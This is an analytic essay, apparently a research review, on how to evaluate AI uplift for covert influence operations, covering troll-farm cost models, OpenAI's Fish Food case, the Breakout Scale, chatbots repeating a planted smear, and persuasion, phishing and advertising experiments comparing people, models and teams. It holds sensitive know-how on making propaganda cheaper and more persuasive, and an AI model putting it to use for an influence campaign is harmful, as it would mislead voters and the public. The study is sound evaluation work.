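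The same work also compares models with Russian troll farm workers, who reportedly earn $660 a month for writing 100 comments a day, and finds a model 147 times as cost-effective. That figure excludes pay for anyone who checks the model's output, so it covers the cost of the model alone. In Musser's formula, if a worker checks comments five times as fast as she writes them, a model can make the work at most five times as cost-effective, however cheap the model becomes.

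Models have also become more reliable. In 2023 it was reasonable to ask whether a model could produce usable drafts a quarter of the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several studies have since found AI-generated content at least as persuasive as non-experts' content, and some have found that it matches experts in static text. Current models should easily exceed that 25% rate for ordinary political posts.

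A refusal counts as an unusable draft, and refusals are now the more likely reason for a low score. For a campaign promoting extremism, the share of usable drafts could be near zero with the newer GPT and Claude models that Kowal and colleagues tested, and near 100% with Gemini 3 Pro. Most influence operations post about ordinary politics, where refusals are probably much rarer.

The assumption that a person reads every post may not last either. Musser acknowledged that an operation meant only to distract people might skip the checking, since the quality of individual posts hardly matters to it. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that even small models now make fully automated production of influence content feasible. Its invented personas stayed in character across different contexts, though that consistency may also make them easier to detect. Operators have a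 strong incentive to drop the checker, because wages account for about 13 of the 15 cents that a post costs in the invented example when 75% of drafts are usable.

### When a stopwatch is enough

Musser's model doesn't show that evaluators must measure how persuasive teams are, because it treats every usable post as equal to a handwritten one. On that assumption, a language model changes only the cost of posts and the number produced per hour, and an evaluator can measure both without an audience. The worker in the example would go from 12 posts an hour to 45 with a language model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time, an uplift of 33 posts an hour.

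Synergy is harder to judge from such a count. A model left alone can write far more than 45 posts an hour, so the worker slows it down, but she also removes the bad quarter. If bad posts go unread, the operation would do better without her, but if one of them exposes the whole network of accounts, her checking is worth the delay.

People and models need to be tested together when the operator's skill changes the result. Musser notes that the speed-up and the share of usable drafts depend on each other. An operator who spends longer on prompts and edits will get more usable posts but check fewer drafts. A test of the model alone measures the share of usable drafts for whatever prompts the evaluator happened to write, and a test of people alone measures their writing speed. Neither test shows how an experienced operator would balance speed against the share of usable drafts.

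Teams may also produce better posts, an effect Musser deliberately left out. Operations have often given themselves away through copied text, stilted phrasing and idioms translated word for word. A model that removes these faults could make the posts more convincing and help the accounts last longer, but cost per post measures neither. To measure how convincing the posts are, an evaluator would have to show them to readers. To measure how long the accounts would last, the evaluator would have to test the posts on a platform's moderators, or at least on people trained to spot fake accounts.

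We also can't tell from a lower cost what the operator will do with the savings. In the example, $500,000 buys one million posts by hand or 3.4 million with the 75% model. A troll farm could publish all 3.4 million, or it could publish the same million and dismiss most of its writers, in which case the public would notice no difference. Some operators may not try to save money at all. Musser suggests that a department whose status depends on its number of staff has little reason to replace them, and he notes that faked videos remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed.

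Writing is also only part of an operation's budget, and some operations spend more on maintaining fake accounts. If writing takes up a fifth of the budget, cutting its cost by 70% saves 14% of the total. The model's share of the cost can be even smaller when it talks to voters directly. Chen and colleagues estimated that recruiting someone through advertising and having a chatbot talk with them would cost $3.68, including 5 cents to run the model. If the conversations worked as well as in their survey experiments, each persuaded voter would cost $74, compared with $100 for conventional video advertisements. Making the model free would reduce the $74 by about a dollar.

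## The case for judging the whole operation

Recruiting a voter through advertising and having a chatbot talk with them would cost $3.68, of which about $3.63 pays for finding the voter. People who want to judge the whole operation think this is typical. They think an operation's success depends mostly on who sees the material, rather than on the model or the writer.

A team test is open to the same objection as a model test. Suppose an evaluator gives a model to twenty former campaign workers, collects their best posts and pays people to read them. The posts may be better than anything the workers or the model would write alone, but the evaluator has still supplied the audience, which a real operation has to find for itself.

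### Fish Food

The clearest example is an operation that OpenAI named Fish Food and described in February 2026. The company had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. The users mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish, some of which Rybar published under its own name. The main user also generated batches of short English comments, and investigators found exact matches on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. Some of the Telegram accounts quoted each other, so two posts from the same source could look like a conversation between strangers.

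The user once generated seven tweets with a single prompt. The investigators found six of them, each posted by a different X account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

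A rough calculation supports this. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. If views rise in proportion to followers, the remaining factor of about 3.6 comes from everything else, including the wording, the timing and X's recommendations.

But nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, so the operator may have saved the best one for the largest account. OpenAI could not establish how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts. It also has an interest in finding that its product was not decisive, although the view counts come from X.

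The comparison also can't show whether AI helped. A model wrote all six tweets, so AI authorship doesn't explain why one did better than another, but it could have helped or hurt all of them equally. To find out, someone would have to post human-written tweets from the same accounts. These figures count views, so they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Rybar's business plans suggest that the network saw distribution as the valuable part. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and supplying a network of accounts to amplify posts. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI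 found no activity in Africa that matched the plans.

### Actors, behaviour and content

Investigators often describe operations by their actors, behaviour and content. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) proposed this framework. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and hides their identity. Behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts, troll farms and paid engagement. Content is the material the campaign spreads.

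François argued that regulators tend to exaggerate the role of content, probably because it is the part everyone can see. Platforms can act on behaviour alone. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts. The company said it had not based the decision on what they posted.

Others have since added distribution to the framework. Alexandre Alaphilippe, who runs the research group EU DisinfoLab, argued in Brookings' *Adding a ‘D’ to the ABC disinformation framework* that a platform's design affects how far material spreads. His group found that Facebook's recommendations had promoted pages run by French white supremacists, helping them reach nearly half a million followers. In *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*, Pamment instead added "degree" and "effect". The *ABCDE Framework* guide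 defines degree as the distribution of the content and the audiences it reached, and effect as its overall impact.

Alaphilippe's point is a problem for anyone who wants to judge whole operations. If a platform's recommendations are responsible for much of the outcome, the same staff with the same model could succeed on one platform and fail on another, or fail after the platform changes its rules. An assessment of one operation at one time might therefore not predict what the next one could do.

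### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI compares operations using the six-point scale from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Nimmo designed the scale so that investigators could rate an operation as soon as they found it, using only evidence that others could check.

| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
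| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3. The material had spread widely across social media, and Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel alone had about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI did not see mainstream news outlets amplify the material.

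The category depends on where the material has spread, which can be a poor guide to how many people saw it. OpenAI gave an operation in Argentina a higher rating, at the low end of Category 4, because regional news sites had carried some of its articles, even though its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. An operation that calls for violence belongs in Category 6 even if hardly anyone sees the call.

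The scale doesn't measure persuasion either. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents this as an advantage, because analysts can estimate an operation's impact without measuring how its targets' behaviour changed. This suits investigators, who can follow a post but usually can't survey its readers. But a Category 4 operation hasn't necessarily changed more minds than a Category 3 operation.

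Operations that avoid attention are also hard to rate. In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a service that used Claude to run fake personas for paying clients, and suggested that investigators needed new ways to evaluate operations that build relationships within communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that covers both such operations and individual conversations between people and AI.

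### Why reach varies more than persuasiveness

Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach varies far more than persuasiveness, and Fish Food fits that argument. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points, and models shifted them by about 12.9 points, or 2.7 times as much. The gap in view counts between the Fish Food tweets was roughly a thousand times larger than this 2.7-fold gap.

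The comparison is loose because a conversation is very different from a tweet. Ratios can also mislead when effects are small. If an ordinary tweet persuades almost nobody, an excellent one could be fifty times as persuasive and still persuade very few people.

Tappin also worked on the 2026 experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite his essay when they discuss what might limit AI persuasion. They point out that platforms and messaging services can use identity checks to keep models from reaching the people they are meant to persuade. They also say that conversations as long as those in their experiments are hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid.

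But we can't infer from the wide variation in reach how much a model changes it. If Rybar gets a better model, its accounts will have the same followers the next day, so any immediate gain has to come from better posts. Suppose a tweet persuades one viewer in 1,000 and a better model raises this to two. With 150,000 views, the improvement would persuade about 150 more people, but with 57 views it would probably persuade nobody else. Persuasiveness therefore matters most for operators who already have an audience. Tappin's argument is a good reason to ask who will use a persuasive model, but it only weakly supports ignoring how persuasive the model is.

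### The case against alarm

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, make a related argument about elections. The fear that AI will flood voters with misinformation depends on three assumptions: that AI helps people produce misinformation more than reliable information, that voters see the result, and that it persuades them. They call the second assumption "the main bottleneck". Voters have limited attention and already receive more political messages than they can absorb. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Most people also get their political news from a few sources they trust, and those sources would risk losing their audience if competitors caught them using AI to mislead.

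Simon and Altay also doubt that misinformation was ever limited by its supply. Anyone can take a photograph out of context or slow down a video. People who want false stories already find plenty, so they have little reason to consume more when AI increases the supply. This objection is stronger against fears about mass-produced content than against fears about persuasive chatbots. It also matters less for operations that aim to stir up people who already agree, since these can succeed by giving people the stories they want.

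Their paper is from July 2025, and some of its evidence is out of date. They wrote that models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but chatbots have since outperformed a campaign advertisement and professional canvassers. These results weaken their doubts about persuasion, but their argument about attention still holds because participants in the newer experiments were paid for their attention.

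They concede that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available, a gap researchers call a data void. A new accusation against a politician often creates one, because journalists need time to check it.

### When chatbots repeat a planted story

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, falsely accused him of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The next day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows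 Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real person whose name the video used said he was not the man in it.

By then, NewsGuard found, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim when asked whether Talarico had been accused of abuse. AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a data void, in which the chatbots absorbed the planted material before there was an authoritative rebuttal. Someone who asked a chatbot about the story would have seen the accusation in an answer from Google or Microsoft rather than from an anonymous account.

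It is unclear how much this added to the video's reach. The 850,000 views came from social media, and there is no comparable figure for how many people saw the chatbots' answers. Storm-1516 also may not have been trying to influence chatbots. It had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle, and chatbots may simply have picked up the new one.

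The case still complicates the argument for judging whole operations, because the models themselves did part of the distribution. Google and Microsoft could test for this before release, without recruiting any operators, by asking their chatbots about planted claims that are only a few hours old. An ordinary persuasion test would miss the problem because it measures what happens when someone instructs a model to persuade. The Breakout Scale would miss it too, since none of its categories mentions chatbots.

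### Can a model help an operator find an audience?

Supporters of team tests reply that distribution is partly a skill, and that operators now use models for it. The main Fish Food user asked ChatGPT for help with campaign plans as well as posts. In the Argentine operation, a user asked it for help following instructions to run fake accounts that each had to post 20 times a day. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement described using AI to monitor and profile targets. A model that helps an operator choose an audience and keep a hundred personas consistent could increase reach as well as improve the writing. Evaluators could measure some of any such gain by giving teams accounts to run instead of posts to write.

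These cases show that operators want such help, but not that it brings them an audience. The Chinese user reported that one unit had published over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's cases also lack a comparison group. To know how much of Fish Food's reach came from ChatGPT, an investigator would need to know what Rybar would have achieved without it. An investigation of a whole operation can therefore show the harm better than a laboratory test can, but it shows less about how much of that harm the model added.

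A model can also increase reach indirectly by saving money. The troll farm in the earlier example saved 35 cents a post, or $350,000 on a million posts. At $3.68 each, the savings would pay for about 95,000 conversations between voters and a chatbot. If the conversations worked as well as those in the survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, they would persuade about 4,700 people. The operator would still need a platform willing to run the advertisements.

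## Do people improve the messages that models write?

The argument for testing the model alone is strongest if operators don't improve what it writes. This is easiest to check with posts, articles and emails, because the operator finishes working on them before anyone reads them. Several experiments compare at least two of the three groups that matter for uplift and synergy: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model.

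### Real propaganda against GPT-3

The oldest comparison is the propaganda experiment that Stanford HAI summarised. Josh Goldstein, who also led the 2023 forecast, ran it with four colleagues in December 2021 on 8,221 Americans. They collected six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three articles on each one's topic.

Each article made one main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Participants first gave their opinion on four of the claims without reading anything about them, and 24.4% agreed. They then read articles on the other two topics. Agreement was 47.4% among people who read the real propaganda and 43.5% among people who read GPT-3's versions. The real propaganda therefore raised agreement by 23.0 percentage points, and GPT-3's versions raised it by 19.1.

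The researchers tried two ways of helping GPT-3. In one, a person read all 18 of its articles and removed the two that never made the intended claim, which raised agreement to 45.6%. The averages imply that the two rejected articles scored about 19 points below the others on their topics. That gap is as large as the effect of an average GPT-3 article, so the rejected articles probably persuaded hardly anyone.

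The other way was to edit the prompt. The original prompt contained a sentence or two from the real propaganda, along with three sample articles on other subjects. The researchers replaced the excerpt with a plain English statement of the claim and cleaned up the samples. Agreement rose to 46.4%. This may slightly overstate the benefit of editing, because the researchers asked participants about the same statement they had given GPT-3.

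With either kind of help, GPT-3's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of the real propaganda. The person added 2.1 percentage points by removing articles and 2.9 by editing the prompt. These gains are more informative than the uplift, which is slightly negative in both cases, because the uplift compares different kinds of people. Foreign propagandists wrote the originals, while fluent English speakers helped GPT-3.

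The experiment's most striking figure is 52.7% agreement, more than 5 points higher than for the real propaganda. It comes from editing the prompt and then taking the best of the three articles on each topic. The researchers identified the best articles afterwards from participants' answers, not by reading them, so the figure describes what an operator with perfect judgement could have achieved.

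### Choosing among a model's drafts

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary people have that judgement. They ran two experiments in late 2022, one with 1,203 Americans on banning smoking in public places and one with 2,016 on banning assault weapons. Participants rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message of a few hundred words.

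For each policy, the researchers collected 50 messages from members of the public and 50 from a model (GPT-3 for smoking and GPT-3.5 for weapons). The human writers competed for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. In a third condition, 300 people each read five of the model's messages and chose the one they thought would be most persuasive. Everyone who wrote or chose messages already favoured the policy.

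On smoking, the human messages had an effect of 3.36 percentage points, the model's messages 3.62 and the chosen messages 5.04. On weapons, the effects were 2.35, 1.81 and 2.35 points, respectively. Choosing therefore seemed to help on smoking, but on weapons it only raised the effect of the model's messages to that of the human ones.

Across both experiments, the chosen messages were more persuasive than the model's unselected ones by 0.94 percentage points, with a margin of error from just below zero to 1.88. This is weak evidence that choosing helps, but it doesn't show that choosing is useless. The model's average effect was 2.7 points, so a gain of 0.94 would make its messages about a third more persuasive.

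The people choosing among the model's messages could not edit them, so the experiment may have missed a more valuable human contribution. Readers thought the model's messages came from better informed and more logical authors, and the human messages from more original authors who told better stories. An editor who added a convincing personal story to the model's facts might have produced a message more persuasive than either kind.

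### Advertisements, emails and appeals for money

People can state an opinion in a survey without giving anything up. Clicks and donations are closer to what a real persuader wants. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, by He, Huang and Meng, measured responses to live advertisements for a shampoo that a Chinese company was launching. In May 2023, 67 employees wrote advertisements by themselves, another 67 wrote them with GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote a third set from the same instructions. The researchers used GPT-4's first answers without changes.

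They then paid to show 353 of these posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, about 48,000 times each. In all three groups, about 0.25% of views led to a response, such as a click, a like or a share, or roughly 120 responses per post. Employees with GPT-4 got about three more per post than employees without it, and GPT-4 alone got about two more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true increase is unlikely to be more than about 8%.

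The researchers also added a product picture to a random half of the posts, which raised responses by at least 28%. The picture mattered much more than whether a person, a model or both wrote the words.

In a separate survey, 1,055 people scored the advertisements from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.62 for employees, 3.68 for GPT-4 and 3.69 for the two together. Together they did a little better than employees alone, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

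In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a link, to 101 people who had signed up for a study without knowing its real purpose. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked.

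Heiding and colleagues concluded that human checking was already becoming redundant, but their groups of about 25 people were too small to establish this from click rates. One extra click changes a group's rate by about 4 points, so the checked emails' 2-point advantage is less than one click. Checking could have raised or lowered the click rate by more than 20 points without the experiment reliably detecting it.

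Fundraising experiments have found similarly small differences. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested letters written by AI and by people, each with and without editing by the other. All four kinds raised donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the researchers told recipients that AI had been involved. Weibo users reacted in the opposite way in 2023, when posts labelled as ChatGPT's work got 48% more responses than the same posts without the label, apparently because people were curious. Neither reaction to disclosure would apply to an influence operation that hid the model's role, as one would be expected to do.

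*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-4.5, but compared it only with people working alone. In each of two experiments, about 650 participants read six short charity appeals and could give away some or all of a bonus of only ten cents. GPT-4.5's appeals raised slightly more than those written by behavioural science students in the first experiment and by ordinary Americans paid to maximise donations in the second.

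Neither group of writers had professional experience in fundraising. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 review by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. The experiment compared the two working separately, so a consultant working with a model might still do better than either alone.

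### What the person uses the model for

The results so far don't distinguish between different ways of working with a model. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large language model in creative work*, found that how a person and a model divide the work matters. They asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements without a model, with a model that wrote the draft, or with a model that only commented on the person's own draft. They then measured how many clicks the advertisements got on social media.

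In Chen and Chan's experiment, when the model wrote the draft, non-experts did not improve significantly and experts did worse than they did without it. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one sees first. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which re-examines the experiment, adds that people revised less when they started from the model's draft. When the model only gave feedback, non-experts improved enough to catch up with the experts.

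Given these results, a single test of teams could mislead. If experienced advertisers had a model draft for them, an evaluator would find negative uplift and might conclude that the model was harmless. An evaluator who gave beginners the same model as a critic would conclude that it turns novices into experts, which is close to the danger that Google's thresholds for weapons are meant to catch. Real operators can try both arrangements and keep the better one, so evaluators should probably do the same.

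Chen and Chan's experiment had no group in which the model worked alone, so the synergy is unknown. If the model alone would have beaten the experts, they may have made its drafts worse by editing them. If it would have done badly, they may have improved poor drafts, but not quite to their usual standard.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 participants had 40 minutes to produce advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person and some with an agent based on GPT-4o, without being told which, and they could divide the work as they liked. The agent could send messages, edit text and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit the finished advertisement.

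In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Ju and Aral report that people working with the agent submitted 50% more advertisements each. Other participants rated their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from human pairs, and their pictures 0.14 points lower.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team had almost the same click rate, and the margin of error makes a difference of more than about 6% unlikely. Each extra point of rated text quality brought about 3.5% more clicks, so an advantage of 0.32 points would bring only about 1% more.

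Neither uplift nor synergy can be calculated because nobody worked alone. The 50% gain in output is for people working with an agent compared with people working with a human partner, and two people may slow each other down by discussing every picture.

Participants who delegated more of the writing to the agent tended to get better text. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which experts did worse with a model's draft. But GPT-4o was a newer model, and most of Ju and Aral's participants were presumably not advertising experts, so they were less likely to write better than the agent. Participants also chose how much to delegate, so delegating more may not be what improved the text.

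Advertisements made with the agent resembled each other more than those made by human pairs, especially when the agent did more of the writing. Click rates don't capture this similarity. It hardly matters to a think tank, but copied and repetitive text has exposed influence operations in the past. An operator who rewrites a model's posts might make each one slightly less persuasive but make a network of fake accounts harder to recognise. An experiment that shows each reader a single message would measure the drop in persuasiveness but not the advantage of being harder to recognise.

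### The results compared

The uplift and synergy figures come from each experiment's averages, including differences too small to be statistically significant.

| Study | Model and year of use | Task and measure | People alone | Model alone | People with model | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, prompt edited | GPT-3, 2021 | Propaganda; effect on share who agree (pp) | 23.0 | 19.1 | 22.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
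| Stanford HAI, failures removed | GPT-3, 2021 | Same | 23.0 | 19.1 | 21.2 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Bai and colleagues, smoking | GPT-3, 2022 | Policy message; effect on average rating (pp) | 3.36 | 3.62 | 5.04 | +1.68 | +1.42 |
| Bai and colleagues, weapons | GPT-3.5, 2022 | Same | 2.35 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Weibo advertisements; response rate | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | About 0 | About 0 |
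| Chen and Chan | Language model, 2023 or earlier | Advertisements; clicks | Baseline | Not tested | Worse for experts given drafts; better for non-experts given feedback | Varies | Unknown |
| Heiding and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Phishing emails; click rate | 54% | 54% | 56% | +2 pp | +2 pp |
| Ju and Aral | GPT-4o, 2024 | Advertisements on X; click rate | Pairs of people only | Not tested | Level with pairs | Unknown | Unknown |
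| Caffier and colleagues | GPT-4.5, 2025 | Charity appeals; donations | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown |
| Niu and colleagues | Generative AI | Fundraising letters; donations | Similar | Similar | Similar | About 0 | About 0 |

Every result in the table that has a date comes from an outdated model. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now only of historical interest, and even GPT-4.5 is more than a year old. The largest apparent synergy between people and a model in a persuasion experiment was with GPT-3, but was not statistically significant. The test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too small to show whether checking helped.

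The table shows no large positive or negative synergy, which gives some support to testing the model alone. In every experiment on short written messages that reports both results, the model alone scored within a few points of the team. This support is limited because none of these experiments gave a model to an experienced political propagandist. The people who chose messages on smoking and weapons were members of the public, and the shampoo company's writers were about 24 years old on average and had only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Apart from Stanford HAI's experiment, the closest study to real propaganda is the survey in *Generative propaganda*, which compared a website's articles from before and after it adopted AI.

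### Why selection adds less as models improve

People seem to have helped GPT-3 more than they helped later models, although the tasks in the table differ too much to prove it. Phishing studies are slightly easier to compare. According to Heiding and colleagues, several studies in 2023 found that models needed human help to match experts, but a year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched experts without help.

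The likely reason is that selection works only when drafts differ in quality. A person can remove the failures, and can then pick the best of what remains. The gain from removing failures is simple to calculate:

gain from removing failures = share of drafts that fail × effect lost per failure

In the propaganda experiment, 2 of GPT-3's 18 articles (11%) failed, and these were about 19 percentage points less persuasive than the rest. By removing them, the person raised average persuasion by 2.1 points (11% of 19). If a newer model failed once in a hundred drafts and the gap were the same, removing the failures would add only 0.2 points.

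The gain from picking the best draft depends on the person's judgement as well:

gain from picking the best = accuracy × k × spread

Spread is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, which measures how much they typically differ from the average. Accuracy is the correlation between the person's judgement and those true effects, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The value of k depends on the number of drafts: if their effects follow a bell curve, it is 0.85 for three drafts and 1.16 for five. With five drafts, the gains in percentage points are:

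| Spread between drafts | Accuracy 0.2 | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pp | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 pp | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 pp | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

People in Bai and colleagues' experiments also chose from five drafts, and gained about 0.94 percentage points. This gain could mean that the drafts varied a lot and people judged them badly (a spread of 4 points and an accuracy of 0.2), or that the drafts were similar and people judged them well (1 point and 0.8). The first explanation is more likely, because Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the public had limited success predicting which political appeals persuade.

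Better models probably reduce both the spread and people's accuracy, because the drafts have fewer obvious faults and the remaining differences are harder for a person to see. The 2025 conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit this explanation, since having a second model pick the replies helped open models much more than commercial ones, which companies had already refined.

The propaganda experiment shows how much operators might gain by testing drafts on readers instead of relying on their own judgment. Choosing the best-scoring of three articles on each topic raised agreement to 52.7%, which was 6.3 points above the average article from the same edited prompts. Some of that gain is luck, because the highest of three scores is often one that chance pushed up. If about 400 people read each article, luck would account for a little under one point.

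The remaining gain is larger than what people achieved by reading and choosing in any of these experiments, and an evaluator who asks volunteers to choose the best post would miss it. But GPT-3's articles varied widely, with an implied spread of about 7 points. A newer model's drafts differ less, so an operator would need more readers to detect the differences.

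## Do people help or hinder a model in live conversation?

In a live conversation the listener is waiting, so an operator has much less time to choose or edit the model's drafts than when preparing a post. But the operator can also see how the listener is reacting, and one who reads people well might notice that an argument is failing and steer the model towards another. It is hard to say whether that judgement is worth the delay, because the main experiments on live persuasion compare people with models and don't test the two working together.

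### Models against expert persuaders

The most thorough comparison comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. They recorded 18,978 text conversations in which either a model or one of 295 people tried to persuade one of 6,923 listeners recruited online.

In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a set position on one of ten British policy questions. Software randomly assigned each listener to a person, a model or a control conversation. Listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all given the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

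The human persuaders ranged from amateurs to professionals:

- Random laypeople came from Prolific, the survey website that also supplied the listeners.
- Selected laypeople had won a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters had competed at world championship level. Before the experiment, each held about five practice conversations with real listeners, which took about an hour and a half.
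- Professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour.

The experts could also win bonuses of £1,000, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for their results.

The models were more persuasive than every group. They beat random laypeople by 8.2 pp and the canvassers, whose own effect was 6.9 pp, by 5.9 pp. They beat the elite debaters by 4.6 pp with the experiments pooled, or by 6.0 pp counting only the models in the same experiment.

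The researchers estimated that no individual persuader was better than the models. This matters because the results above are averages, and an influence operation might hire only the best persuader it could find. People within each group differed little in skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. A debater three standard deviations above the average would gain about 2 points and still be almost 4 points behind the models.

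People also didn't seem to have a better strategy that the models were missing. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones where persuaders relied mainly on facts.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the model

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways to close the gap between elite debaters and the AI that had beaten them. They gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against that AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Separately, they limited some models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

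| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Gap behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 pp |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | None |

Even after coaching, the debaters were 4.1 percentage points behind the unrestricted AI. But the restricted AI was 4.2 points behind, so it had no lead over the coached debaters.

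Making a model write like a hurried person took some care. The researchers could impose the delay with software, but models followed instructions about length only loosely. They therefore reset the target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

The debaters averaged about 51 words by this count. Suppose the researchers had collected 40% of the conversations and the model was averaging 60 words. The new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, to bring the final average back to 51. The restricted AI therefore matched the debaters' length on average, but not message by message.

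The debaters could not have matched the unrestricted AI by trying harder, because they produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. At that pace, a 294-word message would have taken nearly nine minutes.

### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models are more persuasive because they can fit more information into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI.

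Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between people and AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

Listeners' ratings fit this explanation too. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation by only 6 or 7 points. They also found the restricted AI more human, but this evidently didn't make up for the loss of information.

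The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the researchers didn't randomly assign it, so persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways. An R² based on 13 group averages can also be high even if the number of claims predicts little about any one conversation.

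If claims do cause persuasion, each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The reason matters for teams. If each listener cares about only one or two arguments, a perceptive operator could pick them out and make a short message as effective as a long one. But if the length of the list impresses listeners, any cut would make the message less persuasive.

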